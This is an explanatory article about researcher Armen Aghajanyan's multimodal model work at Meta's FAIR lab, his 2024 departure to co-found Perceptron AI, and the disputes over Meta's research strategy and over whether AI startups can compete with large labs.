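# Armen Aghajanyan's departure from Meta and his public remarks on lab strategy

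## Aghajanyan's work at FAIR and his exit in 2024

Armen Aghajanyan is an AI researcher and the chief executive of Perceptron AI, a startup he co-founded in November 2024 to build models that perceive and act in the physical world. Before that he spent about six years at Facebook (now Meta), where he worked at its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) on multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. That work led to Chameleon, a model that can both read and produce text and images, which Meta presented in May 2024. He left the company the same year. His departure bears on wider disputes over whether Meta's push into AI products crowded out the open-ended research that FAIR existed to do, and whether a startup can compete with a large lab that has far more computing power.

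### FAIR's changing place in Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded FAIR in December 2013, as Facebook AI Research. According to Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, its stated mission was to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all". Researchers had a lot of freedom. One who left in 2021 told Goldman that you could pitch a project in robotics, computer vision or speech recognition to your manager "and just do it". Projects did not need a product in view to go ahead, though some results were used in Facebook's products, for example in photo tagging and content moderation.

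In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organisation and presented the change as a new decentralised structure (Meta, 2022). LeCun and his research lab moved into Reality Labs, the division for virtual and augmented reality. Andrew Bosworth, who ran that division, wanted AI researchers closer to the people who build products. He argued that centralised teams reach their limits when the "last mile" is too far for product teams to cover, TweakTown reported. Many FAIR researchers left after the move, according to Goldman.

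OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Meta looked badly behind. FAIR did much to close the gap. In February 2023 its researchers published Llama, a language model that outside researchers could obtain and build on, and Llama 2 followed in July. Goldman credits FAIR with the second model, while Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, credits GenAI, the product organisation for generative AI that Meta had set up in 2023. GenAI ran the Llama work from then on.

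By that time many of Llama's creators had left Meta. More than half of the original paper's 14 authors left within six months of its publication. Two of them co-founded the French startup Mistral AI, and another, Armand Joulin, went to Apple. Goldman cites a September 2023 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that many of those who left quit over an internal battle for compute. The battle was reportedly with a second research team at Meta, which was working on a rival model that the company later abandoned, so the episode is better evidence that compute was scarce inside Meta than that products were crowding out research. Goldman does not name Aghajanyan among those involved.

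The next reorganisation did tie FAIR to products. On 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that FAIR and GenAI would come together in one group. He argued that the next generation of services "requires building full general intelligence", which needed advances in every area of AI. As Kahn pointed out, the announcement was also a recruitment pitch. Zuckerberg told The Verge that the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems, and he supported the pitch by promising 350,000 H100 chips, the most advanced Nvidia then sold. FAIR kept its name and its own head, Joelle Pineau, but one of its former leaders called the consolidation a "blow". *The 'Meta AI mafia' brain drain continues* (Goldman, 2024) reports at least three more high-level departures by the beginning of April.

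### From Microsoft to CM3Leon

Aghajanyan described his early career in a 2023 interview with Itel.am, an Armenian technology site. He started programming at about 12 and wrote a publication on machine learning in high school. Misha Bilenko at Microsoft noticed it and offered him an internship. After school he worked at a startup while studying part time, then joined a team working on language models. He moved to Facebook's research organisation in 2018.

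Much of his work there pursued the idea that a model could learn images the same way it learns words. He was the lead author of *CM3* (January 2022), which introduced a training method called causal masking. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so it can't fill a gap using what comes after it. Causal masking moves a span of a document to the end and leaves a marker in its place, so the model has to produce the span after seeing everything around it.

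This also works across text and images, so one method trains the model both to caption pictures and to generate them. For example, the caption "Image of a chameleon" might be followed by the picture. If the procedure cuts out "a chameleon", the model has to name the animal after seeing the picture, which amounts to captioning. If the caption stays whole, the model has to generate the picture from it.

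Aghajanyan told Itel.am that after ChatGPT came out, his team decided to skip text-only models and work on several kinds of data at once. The first big result was CM3Leon (pronounced "chameleon"), which Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) published on Meta's research site on 14 July 2023. Aghajanyan was one of four joint first authors of the paper, *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models*. Diffusion models dominated image generation at the time. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Models that generated pictures token by token, as language models generate text, could also do well but cost much more to train. Yu and colleagues aimed to show that methods from text models could reduce that cost.

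They trained three versions, with 350 million, 760 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), using only licensed pictures from the stock agency Shutterstock. A search system fetched documents related to each captioned picture and placed them before the training example. The largest version scored a record 4.88 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones (lower is better). Yu and colleagues reported that it took a fifth of the training compute of comparable methods.

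The record depended heavily on the search system, though. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.88 when it could use two retrieved documents for each picture. Without them it scored 10.82, clearly worse than the 7.23 of Parti, a 20-billion-parameter model that also generated images token by token. CM3Leon was good evidence that the recipe could keep training compute low, but weaker evidence that the model itself generated better images than its rivals.

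### How Chameleon works

Chameleon, the successor, dropped the search system and went further with early fusion, which means training one model on text and images together from the start. The more common approach in 2024 was late fusion, in which developers train separate models for each kind of data and then join them. Late fusion works well, but VentureBeat noted that it limits a model's ability to combine information from text and images or to produce documents that mix the two.

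Early fusion starts by turning pictures into tokens, the units a language model processes. In text, tokens are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Pictures need their own tokeniser, and *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) explains that most image tokenisers have three parts. An encoder network compresses the image into a set of vectors (lists of numbers), a second component replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned table, and a decoder network can turn the chosen entries back into pixels. Each entry's position in the table serves as its token.

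*MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chameleon's tokeniser turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, each drawn from a table of 8,192 entries. These image codes are part of Chameleon's full vocabulary of 65,536 entries. CM3Leon had used 1,024 tokens for a picture with a quarter as many pixels.

The model then treats text and images as a single sequence of tokens. A web page with a photograph between two paragraphs becomes text tokens, then 1,024 image tokens, then more text tokens. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads the sequence and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training minimises the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all positions i, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. The formula is the same for text and image tokens. To make a picture,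 the model predicts image tokens one after another, and the tokeniser's decoder converts them to pixels.

Such a model was difficult to train because it tended to become unstable as it grew. To prevent this, Chameleon's developers normalised the vectors that the transformer's attention mechanism compares, so that these could not grow out of control, and moved some of the other normalisation steps.

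Meta trained versions of Chameleon with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. VentureBeat reported that the dataset contained 4.4 trillion tokens and that training took more than 5 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, equivalent to 1,000 chips running for about seven months. The 34-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Chameleon AI model blends text and images*, which would mean it went through the data a little more than twice.

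About 5 million chip-hours was a large budget for a research project, so Aghajanyan's team was not short of compute in 2023. But it was small compared with what Meta was buying. The 350,000 newer chips that Zuckerberg promised in January 2024 could supply that many chip-hours in about 15 hours.

The larger Chameleon model beat earlier models such as Flamingo and LLaVA-1.5 at answering questions about images and writing captions, and it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4V. It roughly matched Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B and Google's Gemini Pro on text-only tests of common sense and reading comprehension. This mattered because models that learn to handle images often get worse at text. Human evaluators preferred Chameleon's answers to those of Gemini Pro and GPT-4V on open-ended questions that called for a mix of text and pictures. Meta ran that comparison itself, on the kind of task it had designed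 Chameleon for.

These were good results for early 2024. Since then, training one model on mixed data from the start has held up better than Chameleon's way of representing images. *Transfusion* (2024) reported better results in controlled comparisons by generating images through diffusion inside the same model. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found that early and late fusion perform about equally when both are trained from scratch, with early fusion slightly ahead at small compute budgets.

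### What Meta released and what it held back

In May 2024, Aghajanyan called early-fusion models the future and described Chameleon as only the beginning of what Meta would share about the approach, The Decoder reported. He said the model was already five months old and that the team had made a lot of progress since. That would place its training around December 2023, shortly before Meta consolidated FAIR with GenAI.

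On 18 June Meta released "key components" of the system's 7-billion- and 34-billion-parameter models under a research-only licence. The released versions accepted text and images but produced only text. Meta (2024) held back the image generation model, explaining that it had taken steps to develop the models responsibly but that "risks remain". It did not name the risks, but said it hoped outside researchers would use the released models to design new ways of detecting and reducing them.

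The decision removed the ability that most set Chameleon apart, which was generating documents that combined text and images with a single network. Many models could already write about a picture, but very few could do this, and outsiders could not test that part of Meta's results on the released models. Meta's shorter announcement, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024), described Chameleon as able to output any combination of text and images and did not mention the restriction, so readers could easily have missed it.

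### The exit and the founding of Perceptron

Aghajanyan's work at FAIR continued into the summer with MoMa, a version of Chameleon that needed less compute to train. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the network's parameters. Lin and colleagues instead split part of each layer into separate blocks, known as experts, and reserved four for text and four for images, reasoning that the two kinds of token carry information differently. Trained on 1 trillion tokens, their 1.4-billion-parameter model needed 3.7 times less computation than a standard one to reach the same training loss (its error in predicting the next token). A conventional design, with eight experts shared between text and images, needed 3 times less. In practice, the advantage over the standard model was somewhat smaller because the new design processed tokens 17% more slowly.

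Aghajanyan shared first authorship of this paper with Victoria Lin and Akshat Shrivastava, later his co-founder. The paper is also the best evidence of when he left. The version dated 13 August 2024 lists every author under Meta FAIR, but Aghajanyan gives a private email address, while Lin and Shrivastava give Meta ones. He had used a Meta address a year earlier on the CM3Leon paper. The addresses suggest that by mid-August he had left or was about to, and that Shrivastava was still at the company. This isn't proof, since researchers sometimes give a private address so that readers can reach them after a planned move, or for no particular reason.

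The Decoder described Aghajanyan as a Meta researcher when it covered Chameleon in May 2024. Perceptron AI says that he and Shrivastava, "both former research scientists" at FAIR, founded the company in November 2024. He therefore left between May and November, probably in the first half of that period. Neither the MoMa paper nor the company's statement gives a reason.

He had at least thought about starting a company before. In the 2023 interview he said that if he founded an AI company, he would choose a country whose laws protected it from possible losses, and he praised Israel and Japan for letting developers train models on whatever data they wanted. He stayed in the United States, where Perceptron is based in Bellevue, Washington. Aghajanyan is its chief executive and Shrivastava is its chief technology officer.

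## What he said about large labs, and the replies

Few remarks about large labs can be reliably attributed to Aghajanyan, and none of them criticises FAIR or explains why he left it. The fullest are in his interview with Itel.am, which he gave while still at Meta, probably in the second half of 2023. The other main statement, about the cost of AI models, dates from May 2026, when he was running Perceptron. Meta is not known to have replied directly to either, and the closest thing to a reply is what its executives said about the same questions at around the same time.

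### The bet on multimodal models

Aghajanyan told Itel.am that when ChatGPT came out, Meta was following the field but was "behind the space". Against that background, his team decided to skip text-only models and planned to work with audio, video and code as well as images. His remark about Meta's position is one of his more credible ones, because he saw that position directly and an employee has little to gain from saying that his company is behind.

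He didn't explain why being behind was a reason to skip a step. He probably meant that a team starting late on text models would have spent a long time matching OpenAI's results before it could offer anything new. There was more room for new work on models that could both read and generate several kinds of data, but they were also riskier because nobody knew whether one network could learn all of this without getting worse at text.

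Meta as a whole did not take that risk. Its Llama models handled only text, and Llama 2 came out in the same month as CM3Leon. If the multimodal work had failed, Meta would still have had a competitive language model. Aghajanyan was describing what one team did inside a lab that could fund several approaches at once, and he did not present it as a rule for how much risk a lab should take.

He has made a similar bet at Perceptron, with much less to fall back on. According to VentureBeat, the company spent 16 months developing a "multi-modal recipe" from scratch before releasing its main model, Mk1, in May 2026. That suggests the work began around January 2025, about two months after the company was founded. The plan also resembles the one he described in 2023. CM3Leon and Chameleon handled text and images, but not the audio and video he had mentioned to Itel.am. Perceptron says it aims to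 build AI that processes "video, audio, text, and sensor data in real-time".

### Compute and people

Aghajanyan spoke most clearly about resources when Itel.am asked him about Armenia. He was working with YerevaNN, a machine learning lab there, whose co-founder, Hrant Khatchatrian, he had met at a conference in 2019. He thought the country had strong engineers, though not many, and that its most fundamental problem in machine learning was a lack of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. "One of my interns has more GPUs than all of Armenia," he said, and he called the shortage a "strategic misjudgement".

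He reasoned that ChatGPT had changed what a lab needed. Since its launch, he said, his own team had been working in a "very high compute regime". YerevaNN had to decide whether it wanted to remain a niche academic group or become one of the top ten labs in the world within five years. He thought reaching the top ten would require good researchers, but that they could not make up for a lack of hardware.

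The remark about the intern was probably an exaggeration, but it shows how much compute a researcher at Meta could take for granted. It seems to conflict with the reported battle over compute among Llama's creators, which Fortune (2025) recalled. Both accounts can be true, because an intern can have plenty of chips for small experiments while two teams that want to train flagship models can't both get the thousands they need. Aghajanyan did not tell Itel.am how Meta divided its chips between teams, or whether he thought the division was fair.

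Zuckerberg's recruitment pitch in January 2024 rested on the same premise, that researchers need an enormous amount of compute to do important work. Aghajanyan left within the year for a company that could not hope to match the chips Zuckerberg had promised, so access to chips did not outweigh his reasons for leaving, whatever they were.

He also did not think hardware was enough by itself. He said Armenia had so few machine learning specialists partly because it had no formal degree in the field. Since February, he and others had been working on a plan to raise capital for computing infrastructure there. They would first "speculatively teach" Armenian specialists how to train large language models, so that someone could use the chips once they arrived. This is the only place in the interview where he set out an order for investing in people and compute, and it applied to a country with very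 little of either. A lab like FAIR had plenty of both, and its problem was instead choosing between projects.

His plan to raise money for GPUs also gave him a reason to say that GPUs decide which labs succeed. He may still be right, and his work at Meta gave him good grounds for thinking so, but his claim about the top ten labs was a general forecast for which he gave no examples.

### Building models or building services

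In the interview, Aghajanyan also said that Armenia could grow quickly by selling technology services, as India had, but warned that this would be a trap. He argued that the country's population was too small to support a service economy and that models like GPT-4 were about to take over much of that work anyway. He wanted Armenians to go into "deep tech", fields such as machine learning and biotechnology that depend on difficult scientific or engineering work.

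In the same 2023 interview, he said that regulation was "not going to work" because progress can't be stopped. He thought societies would have to adapt instead, and that a small population was an advantage because a small country can change course quickly. He didn't see the same advantage for small labs, and said that one without GPUs would stay small.

His choice of company fits the advice he gave to Armenia. Perceptron develops its own models, while many AI startups build services on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Following that advice carries a risk for a startup that he did not face at Meta, because developing models needs more compute than any other part of the business.

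### Research and product

Aghajanyan said nothing to Itel.am about how a lab should divide its people between research and product, although Meta set up its GenAI group that same year. The closest available evidence of his approach is how Perceptron, where he is chief executive, describes itself to job applicants. It says it is a small team that blends research and engineering "with a bias toward shipping", in which everyone contributes directly and "owns their impact on real products". The text is unsigned, so these may not be his words, and companies tend to describe themselves flatteringly when they are hiring.

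This is far from the freedom of the old FAIR, and closer to what Andrew Bosworth wanted when the lab moved into his division in 2022. Aghajanyan left FAIR as Meta was tying it more closely to products, but Perceptron's description of itself gives no reason to think he objected to that change. If he did, his objection was probably not to product work itself.

Bosworth, however, was trying to connect a research lab to separate product teams in a company with tens of thousands of employees. In a small startup, the same people can do the research and see what customers do with it, so they have no handover to manage and no second team to compete with for chips. This arrangement may work well at Perceptron even if Meta could not copy it.

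### Cost as an opening for startups

By May 2026 Aghajanyan was claiming that a startup could beat large labs on the cost of visual understanding. In a release announcing Mk1, which analyses video, Perceptron quoted him as saying that the most advanced visual understanding had until then come with a cost "out of reach for most industrial and consumer applications", and that the company had "changed that".

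The argument depends on how much video these customers have. A factory checking for product defects or safety violations may need to run the software on many cameras all day, so a price that is acceptable for occasional questions quickly becomes too high. Mk1 costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, which VentureBeat put at about 80–90% less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A customer would pay $16.50 to process 100 million tokens of video and receive 1 million tokens of analysis. If VentureBeat's figure is right, the same job would cost roughly $83 to $165 at a large rival.

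The prices are public, but he gave no figures in the release for his much broader claim that most industrial and consumer uses were previously unaffordable. A low price also doesn't prove that a model is cheap to run, because a startup may accept losses to win its first customers. The release was a sales announcement, so he had an obvious interest in presenting cost as the main thing large labs had got wrong.

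In 2023 he was talking about what a lab needs to train large models, and in 2026 about what customers pay to use them. The two remarks therefore don't show that he changed his mind, from thinking compute decides which labs matter to thinking a clever startup can work around it. A company can be short of chips for training and still sell a cheap model, especially if it specialises in one kind of task instead of trying to match its rivals at everything.

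His interest in doing more with less compute also predates Perceptron. At Meta, which had far more chips than Perceptron could expect to have, he worked on CM3Leon and MoMa, both attempts to train multimodal models at lower cost. The savings let Meta's researchers train a better model on the same budget, whereas low cost is a large part of what Perceptron sells.

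## Whether product work crowded out research at Meta

Aghajanyan is not known to have complained that Meta's products crowded out its research, but other former FAIR employees have. Their criticism became public in April 2025, shortly after Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, announced that she was leaving. Within days of her announcement, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models from its GenAI group, to a poor reception. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees about what was happening to FAIR, and got replies from LeCun, Pineau and the company.

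### Three views of FAIR

The former employees told Goldman that FAIR had been withering for years. They said that since Meta combined FAIR with GenAI in January 2024, the company had steadily moved resources from open-ended research to product work, and that FAIR got less compute than the generative AI teams. One researcher, who left in 2023 to found a startup, thought Zuckerberg "clearly values GenAI over FAIR". Goldman counted at least eight top researchers who had left in the previous year. Aghajanyan left during that period, but Goldman doesn't name the researchers she counted.

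The worry that product work crowded out research is serious because a company can stop exploratory work for a year or two without noticing any loss. FAIR produced the first Llama quickly because it already had people who knew how to build language models. If Meta put all such people to work on the next version of an existing product, it might get a better product that year but have nothing to follow it with.

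LeCun, who was running FAIR until Meta found a successor to Pineau, replied that this was "most definitely not the death of FAIR". He argued that a separate product group helped the lab by leaving it free to work on what he calls advanced machine intelligence (AMI). By this he means systems that understand the world, reason, plan, and learn as efficiently as animals and humans. He doubted that language models would ever reach that level, so from his point of view FAIR lost little when another team took over Llama. Pineau said that exploratory research still had strong support at Meta and that she was leaving because the time was right for her.

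Both still worked at Meta when they replied, which made open criticism difficult. Meta said that its commitment to FAIR remained strong, but it defended the lab partly by its value to products, saying that FAIR's long-term goals would "ultimately allow us to build our best products".

Others didn't mind that FAIR had changed. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, did some of his PhD research there in 2019. He remembered it as a professor's job with far more compute and better pay, but called that a "honeymoon period" and the return to products a "natural evolution". Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team the company laid off in 2022, said it would be "great if FAIR disappears". He thought that companies that want fundamental research should fund universities without conditions, and that their own researchers should work closely with product teams so that each side learns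 from the other. Under this arrangement, company researchers would find out quickly whether an idea works in practice, and long-term projects would no longer depend on a company's changing priorities.

LeCun and the former employees therefore disagreed about whether FAIR had lost resources or had only handed over Llama. If it did lose resources, the cause could have been pressure to ship products or disappointment with the results. Meijer disagreed with both sides about whether Meta should have been paying for exploratory research at all.

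### What happened to FAIR

In May 2025 Meta split its generative AI organisation in two. According to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, an AI products team took charge of the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A unit called AGI Foundations took charge of the Llama models and work on reasoning, voice and multimedia. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, wrote that the aim was to give each organisation more ownership and reduce dependencies between teams.

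FAIR stayed outside both groups, as LeCun's account would suggest. However, one of its teams moved to AGI Foundations, the unit responsible for Llama. The change was small, but it took people out of the research lab who worked on multimedia, a field close to Aghajanyan's.

The new structure lasted about a month. In June, Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Fortune (2025) reported. He made Alexandr Wang its leader and Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang had co-founded Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in it as part of hiring him, according to Fortune (2026). Within the new organisation, TBD Lab worked on large language models.

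That October, Meta moved to cut about 600 AI jobs. Nusca (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*, reported that the cuts affected FAIR, the product-related AI teams and the AI infrastructure teams. Meta spared TBD Lab, which kept hiring. Wang told staff that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and that each person would have more scope and impact. This may well be true, but it would apply to almost any large team, so it doesn't explain why Meta chose these.

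The October cuts are the clearest public evidence that FAIR lost resources. The lab had around 1,000 employees that spring, according to a Financial Times figure that Goldman cites, but it is not public how many of the 600 lost jobs were at FAIR. The cuts fit poorly with the idea that products were crowding out research, because product teams lost jobs too and the group that Meta protected was doing research on large language models. By late 2025, Meta's other research was competing for resources with large language model research at least as much as with products.

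LeCun's departure supports this reading. He confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years to found AMI Labs, a startup named after his research programme. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, quotes him as saying that the startup would continue the work he had been doing with colleagues at FAIR and elsewhere. Seven months earlier, he had described that work as FAIR's new beginning.

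His exit makes his reply to the former employees look much too optimistic. Still, his public complaint was about the direction of the field. He said that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI and that anyone who wanted to pursue his kind of research had to go elsewhere. He could have left for that reason even if Meta had given FAIR plenty of chips. Meta planned a partnership with AMI Labs, which looks a little like Meijer's proposal to do long-term research outside the company, except that Meta did not invest.

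The claim about compute is much harder to check, because Meta told Goldman that it does not comment on how it allocates compute. Most of the critics were anonymous, and the two anonymous researchers whose departure dates she gives left in 2021 and 2023. Both had left FAIR before the January 2024 consolidation, so they presumably knew only second-hand what happened after it.

Even if critics were right that FAIR got less compute than the generative AI teams, that alone would prove little, because training a flagship model takes far more chips than most exploratory projects do. Meta was also spending so much on new infrastructure that FAIR's share could have fallen while the number of chips it used went up. Settling the matter would take several years of internal figures.

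### What went wrong with Llama 4

Critics of Llama 4 complained that Meta had rushed the release and was falling behind open models such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. There was also a dispute about its test scores. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Meta had submitted a specially tuned version to LMArena, a leaderboard for AI models, and then released a different one that performed worse.

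Llama 4 came from GenAI, so its failure can't explain why Meta had already sidelined FAIR. Llama was still doing well when GenAI took it over and when Meta consolidated the two groups. Pressure to compete with OpenAI and Google better explains those decisions. Weak results explain much more of what happened after April 2025, when Zuckerberg rebuilt the whole organisation. FAIR then lost jobs in that reorganisation, which GenAI's model had triggered.

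Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave an explanation that partly supports the critics in a July 2026 interview, *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He said that a lab needs some people to improve its current model incrementally and others to look for entirely new strategies, which he called "pathfinding". He said Meta had put everything it had into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When it came to build Llama 4, it was behind its rivals on reasoning and on mixture of experts, the kind of design that FAIR had used in MoMa.

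This is a striking admission from the executive who in 2022 wanted AI researchers closer to product teams. But by pathfinding he meant looking for better ways to build large language models, and much of FAIR's traditional work, such as robotics, would not have provided that. MoMa also shows that FAIR was already working on one of the techniques he listed. In that case at least, Meta had done some of the exploring, and the difficulty may have been getting the results into Llama.

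An outside analysis points to problems of execution. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) examined Behemoth, the large Llama 4 model that Meta used to train the smaller ones it released. They believe it failed partly because of chunked attention, which divides a long text into blocks to save memory. The first token in each block can't look back at the previous block, except in a few layers of the network, which makes it harder for a model to follow reasoning that runs across several blocks. They think Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem.

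Meta also made large changes to Behemoth during training. The model was a mixture of experts, and at first each expert selected the tokens it would process. This spreads the work evenly during training but suits text generation badly, because the model produces one token at a time and the experts have very few to choose from. Meta switched partway through to sending each token to its most suitable experts. Patel and colleagues judge that the result was clearly worse than if Meta had used that method from the start. Meta also switched midway from public data collections to its own web crawler, and had trouble cleaning the new data and removing duplicates.

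Patel and colleagues found too many competing research directions and no leader able to choose between them, whereas Bosworth described a shortage of new ideas. Both could be right if Meta had plenty of proposals but had tested few of them properly. In that case, a bigger budget for exploratory research would not have rescued Llama 4 without better testing and clearer decisions. But Patel and colleagues were working from outside the company, and they present their technical diagnosis as what they believe happened.

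Zuckerberg's own explanation is mainly about people. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* reports that he told the podcast ACCESS in September 2025 that Meta hadn't been on track to be at the frontier, so he decided to "take a step back and build a new lab". Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, describes how he reached that decision. He called Wang for advice in April 2025, shortly after the release of Llama 4, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo whose main points were that Meta needed a small number of very good people and had to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg has an interest in this account, since blaming the old team helps justify what he spent on the new one.

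### What the reorganised labs released

The new organisation's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and, unlike the Llama models, was closed. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that it trailed two Chinese open models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. They tested an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, before its release in July and thought it roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in general agent work, but they had no plans to use it themselves.

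The Decoder reported that Meta's plans for AI agents were running late that summer. In August the company reportedly dropped an AI-focused restructuring, which would have eliminated thousands of jobs, because the AI wasn't good enough (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*).

Meta did better in the autumn. It launched Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September, and people downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, the new lab's first model that Meta calls frontier-class. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model as the product of a "ground-up overhaul" that began fourteen months earlier.

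Three days later Meta returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "natively multimodal", a term that usually means early fusion. FAIR had tested that approach with Chameleon more than two years earlier, but Meta does not say whether the new model draws on that work.

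Meta introduced Muse Ember, a small model for repetitive agent work, in November. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (Meta, 2026) reports that Muse Ember equals the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, based on estimated costs for Muse Ember.

These releases are good evidence that Meta recovered from Llama 4, and they somewhat support Meijer's view that a company should concentrate on fewer projects. But Meta also hired many researchers from its rivals and greatly increased its spending, so it isn't clear how much the narrower focus helped. The releases also don't rule out that cutting back at FAIR did harm. According to Bosworth, Llama 3 was a success too, and the damage appeared only when Meta tried to build the next model.

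Research at Meta now has a more practical aim. Dawn Song became vice president of AI research in June 2026. In *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, Hale (2026) reported that Song described the next frontier as agents that are "economically valuable". According to Kan and colleagues, about 3,000 engineers moved to full-time work on tasks and environments for training models. Some exploratory projects may well continue, but these priorities differ greatly from the freedom of the old FAIR.

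People have also left Meta's favoured teams. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid researchers in the industry, worked at TBD Lab, and news of his departure came the day after the Muse launch. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch's reasons were unclear. Because researchers also leave well-resourced teams, the departures from FAIR, including Aghajanyan's, are weak evidence that FAIR was short of resources.

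### Whether Meta should fund exploratory research

Meta's leaders have given good reasons for developing their own models. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta also rents models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that having its own competitive model limits how much they can charge. That is a reason to have a strong model team, but it doesn't require a lab like the old FAIR. Bosworth also said, however, that in developing new ways for people to interact with computers, Meta tries to follow the example of Xerox PARC and Bell Labs, two famous corporate research centres. He evidently doesn't share Meijer's view that companies should leave fundamental research to universities.

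The first Llama, which FAIR published three months after ChatGPT came out, is the best argument for funding such research inside a company. A university group would have struggled to do the same without a lot of compute, as Aghajanyan's remarks about Armenia suggest, so Meijer's grants would have to be very large to replace a lab like FAIR. But Meta couldn't keep all the benefits, because some of Llama's authors took what they knew to Mistral AI, which became a competitor.

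## Whether startups can compete with large labs

Several senior people left Meta for startups in the spring of 2024, and two computer scientists explained at the time why this might be a good move. One of them, Erik Meijer, had just left Meta himself. He told Goldman that competition was making language models more powerful and cheaper, so a small company could rent a model and concentrate on what it built on top. He wrote on LinkedIn that there was "really no advantage to be inside a large corp" for that kind of work, according to Data Center Dynamics.

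Sceptics call startups built on another company's model "wrappers" and expect the model's owner to copy them. Meijer answered that Facebook could be called a wrapper on MySQL, a database Oracle owns, yet Oracle couldn't easily replace Facebook. But Oracle never tried to run a social network, whereas the owners of large AI models sell assistants and agents. Meijer planned to build an AI assistant for businesses, which is closer to their products than Facebook was to Oracle's.

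The other was Anshumali Shrivastava of Rice University (not Akshat Shrivastava, the co-founder of Perceptron). He argued that managers at large companies can't move at a "disruptive pace" because they would risk their existing customers and market. This is plausible where a new product threatens an old one, but it fits Meta less well, since Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's whole AI organisation within months of Llama 4. Shrivastava also thought the opportunity would be short and that large companies would buy many of the startups. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, similarly told Goldman that startups do well whenever a new platform appears, but incumbents often regain control once it is clear which applications are useful.

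Meijer conceded that anyone who wanted to train new general-purpose models had to join a big company, because training them costs billions. His case for startups therefore doesn't cover a company like Perceptron, which trains models.

### The gap in capital

Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* made the opposing case in November 2025. Competing at the frontier takes enormous compute, access to data and a tolerance for long losses, all of which favour companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. Training one frontier-sized model could already cost hundreds of millions of dollars and might soon approach $1 billion. These companies can pay for this out of their profits, while even OpenAI might have to borrow.

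Fortune reported in October 2026 that Meta planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for the year. At the maximum, this is about $400 million a day, enough to cover a $1 billion training run in two and a half days. The money also pays for data centres that run Meta's other services, but no startup of ordinary size has a comparable budget.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives, is the obvious counterexample, since it is now one of the leading labs. But it got there by raising money on the scale that Axios described, much of it from incumbents. Google and Amazon had invested heavily by late 2025, and Microsoft and Nvidia had just announced another $15 billion. Anthropic's success is therefore little evidence that a new company can reach the frontier cheaply.

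Perceptron is trying something different with far less money. It reportedly raised $21 million, which Meta would spend in about an hour and a quarter at its planned rate. The figure appeared in August 2026, and Perceptron's product pages do not confirm it. NeuronFeed's *What Perceptron AI does* had already listed Bessemer Venture Partners, S32 and Foundation Capital as backers in June, so the money may have arrived earlier.

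The sum is modest even among startups working on vision. Elorian, which former Google DeepMind researcher Andrew Dai co-founded, announced $55 million in funding at a $300 million valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026). Dai thinks the big labs' models understand images about as well as a three-year-old does. If he is right, a small company has a better chance in vision than in writing or programming, where the large labs have focused.

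### Isaac 0.1

Perceptron released its first model, Isaac 0.1, in September 2025. It answers questions about images and marks the part of the image each answer refers to. For example, a technician could photograph a machine, ask what is broken, and get an answer with the damaged area highlighted. A factory can also put a few labelled pictures of a new defect into the prompt, and the model will look for that defect in other images. Older detection software would usually need retraining to do this.

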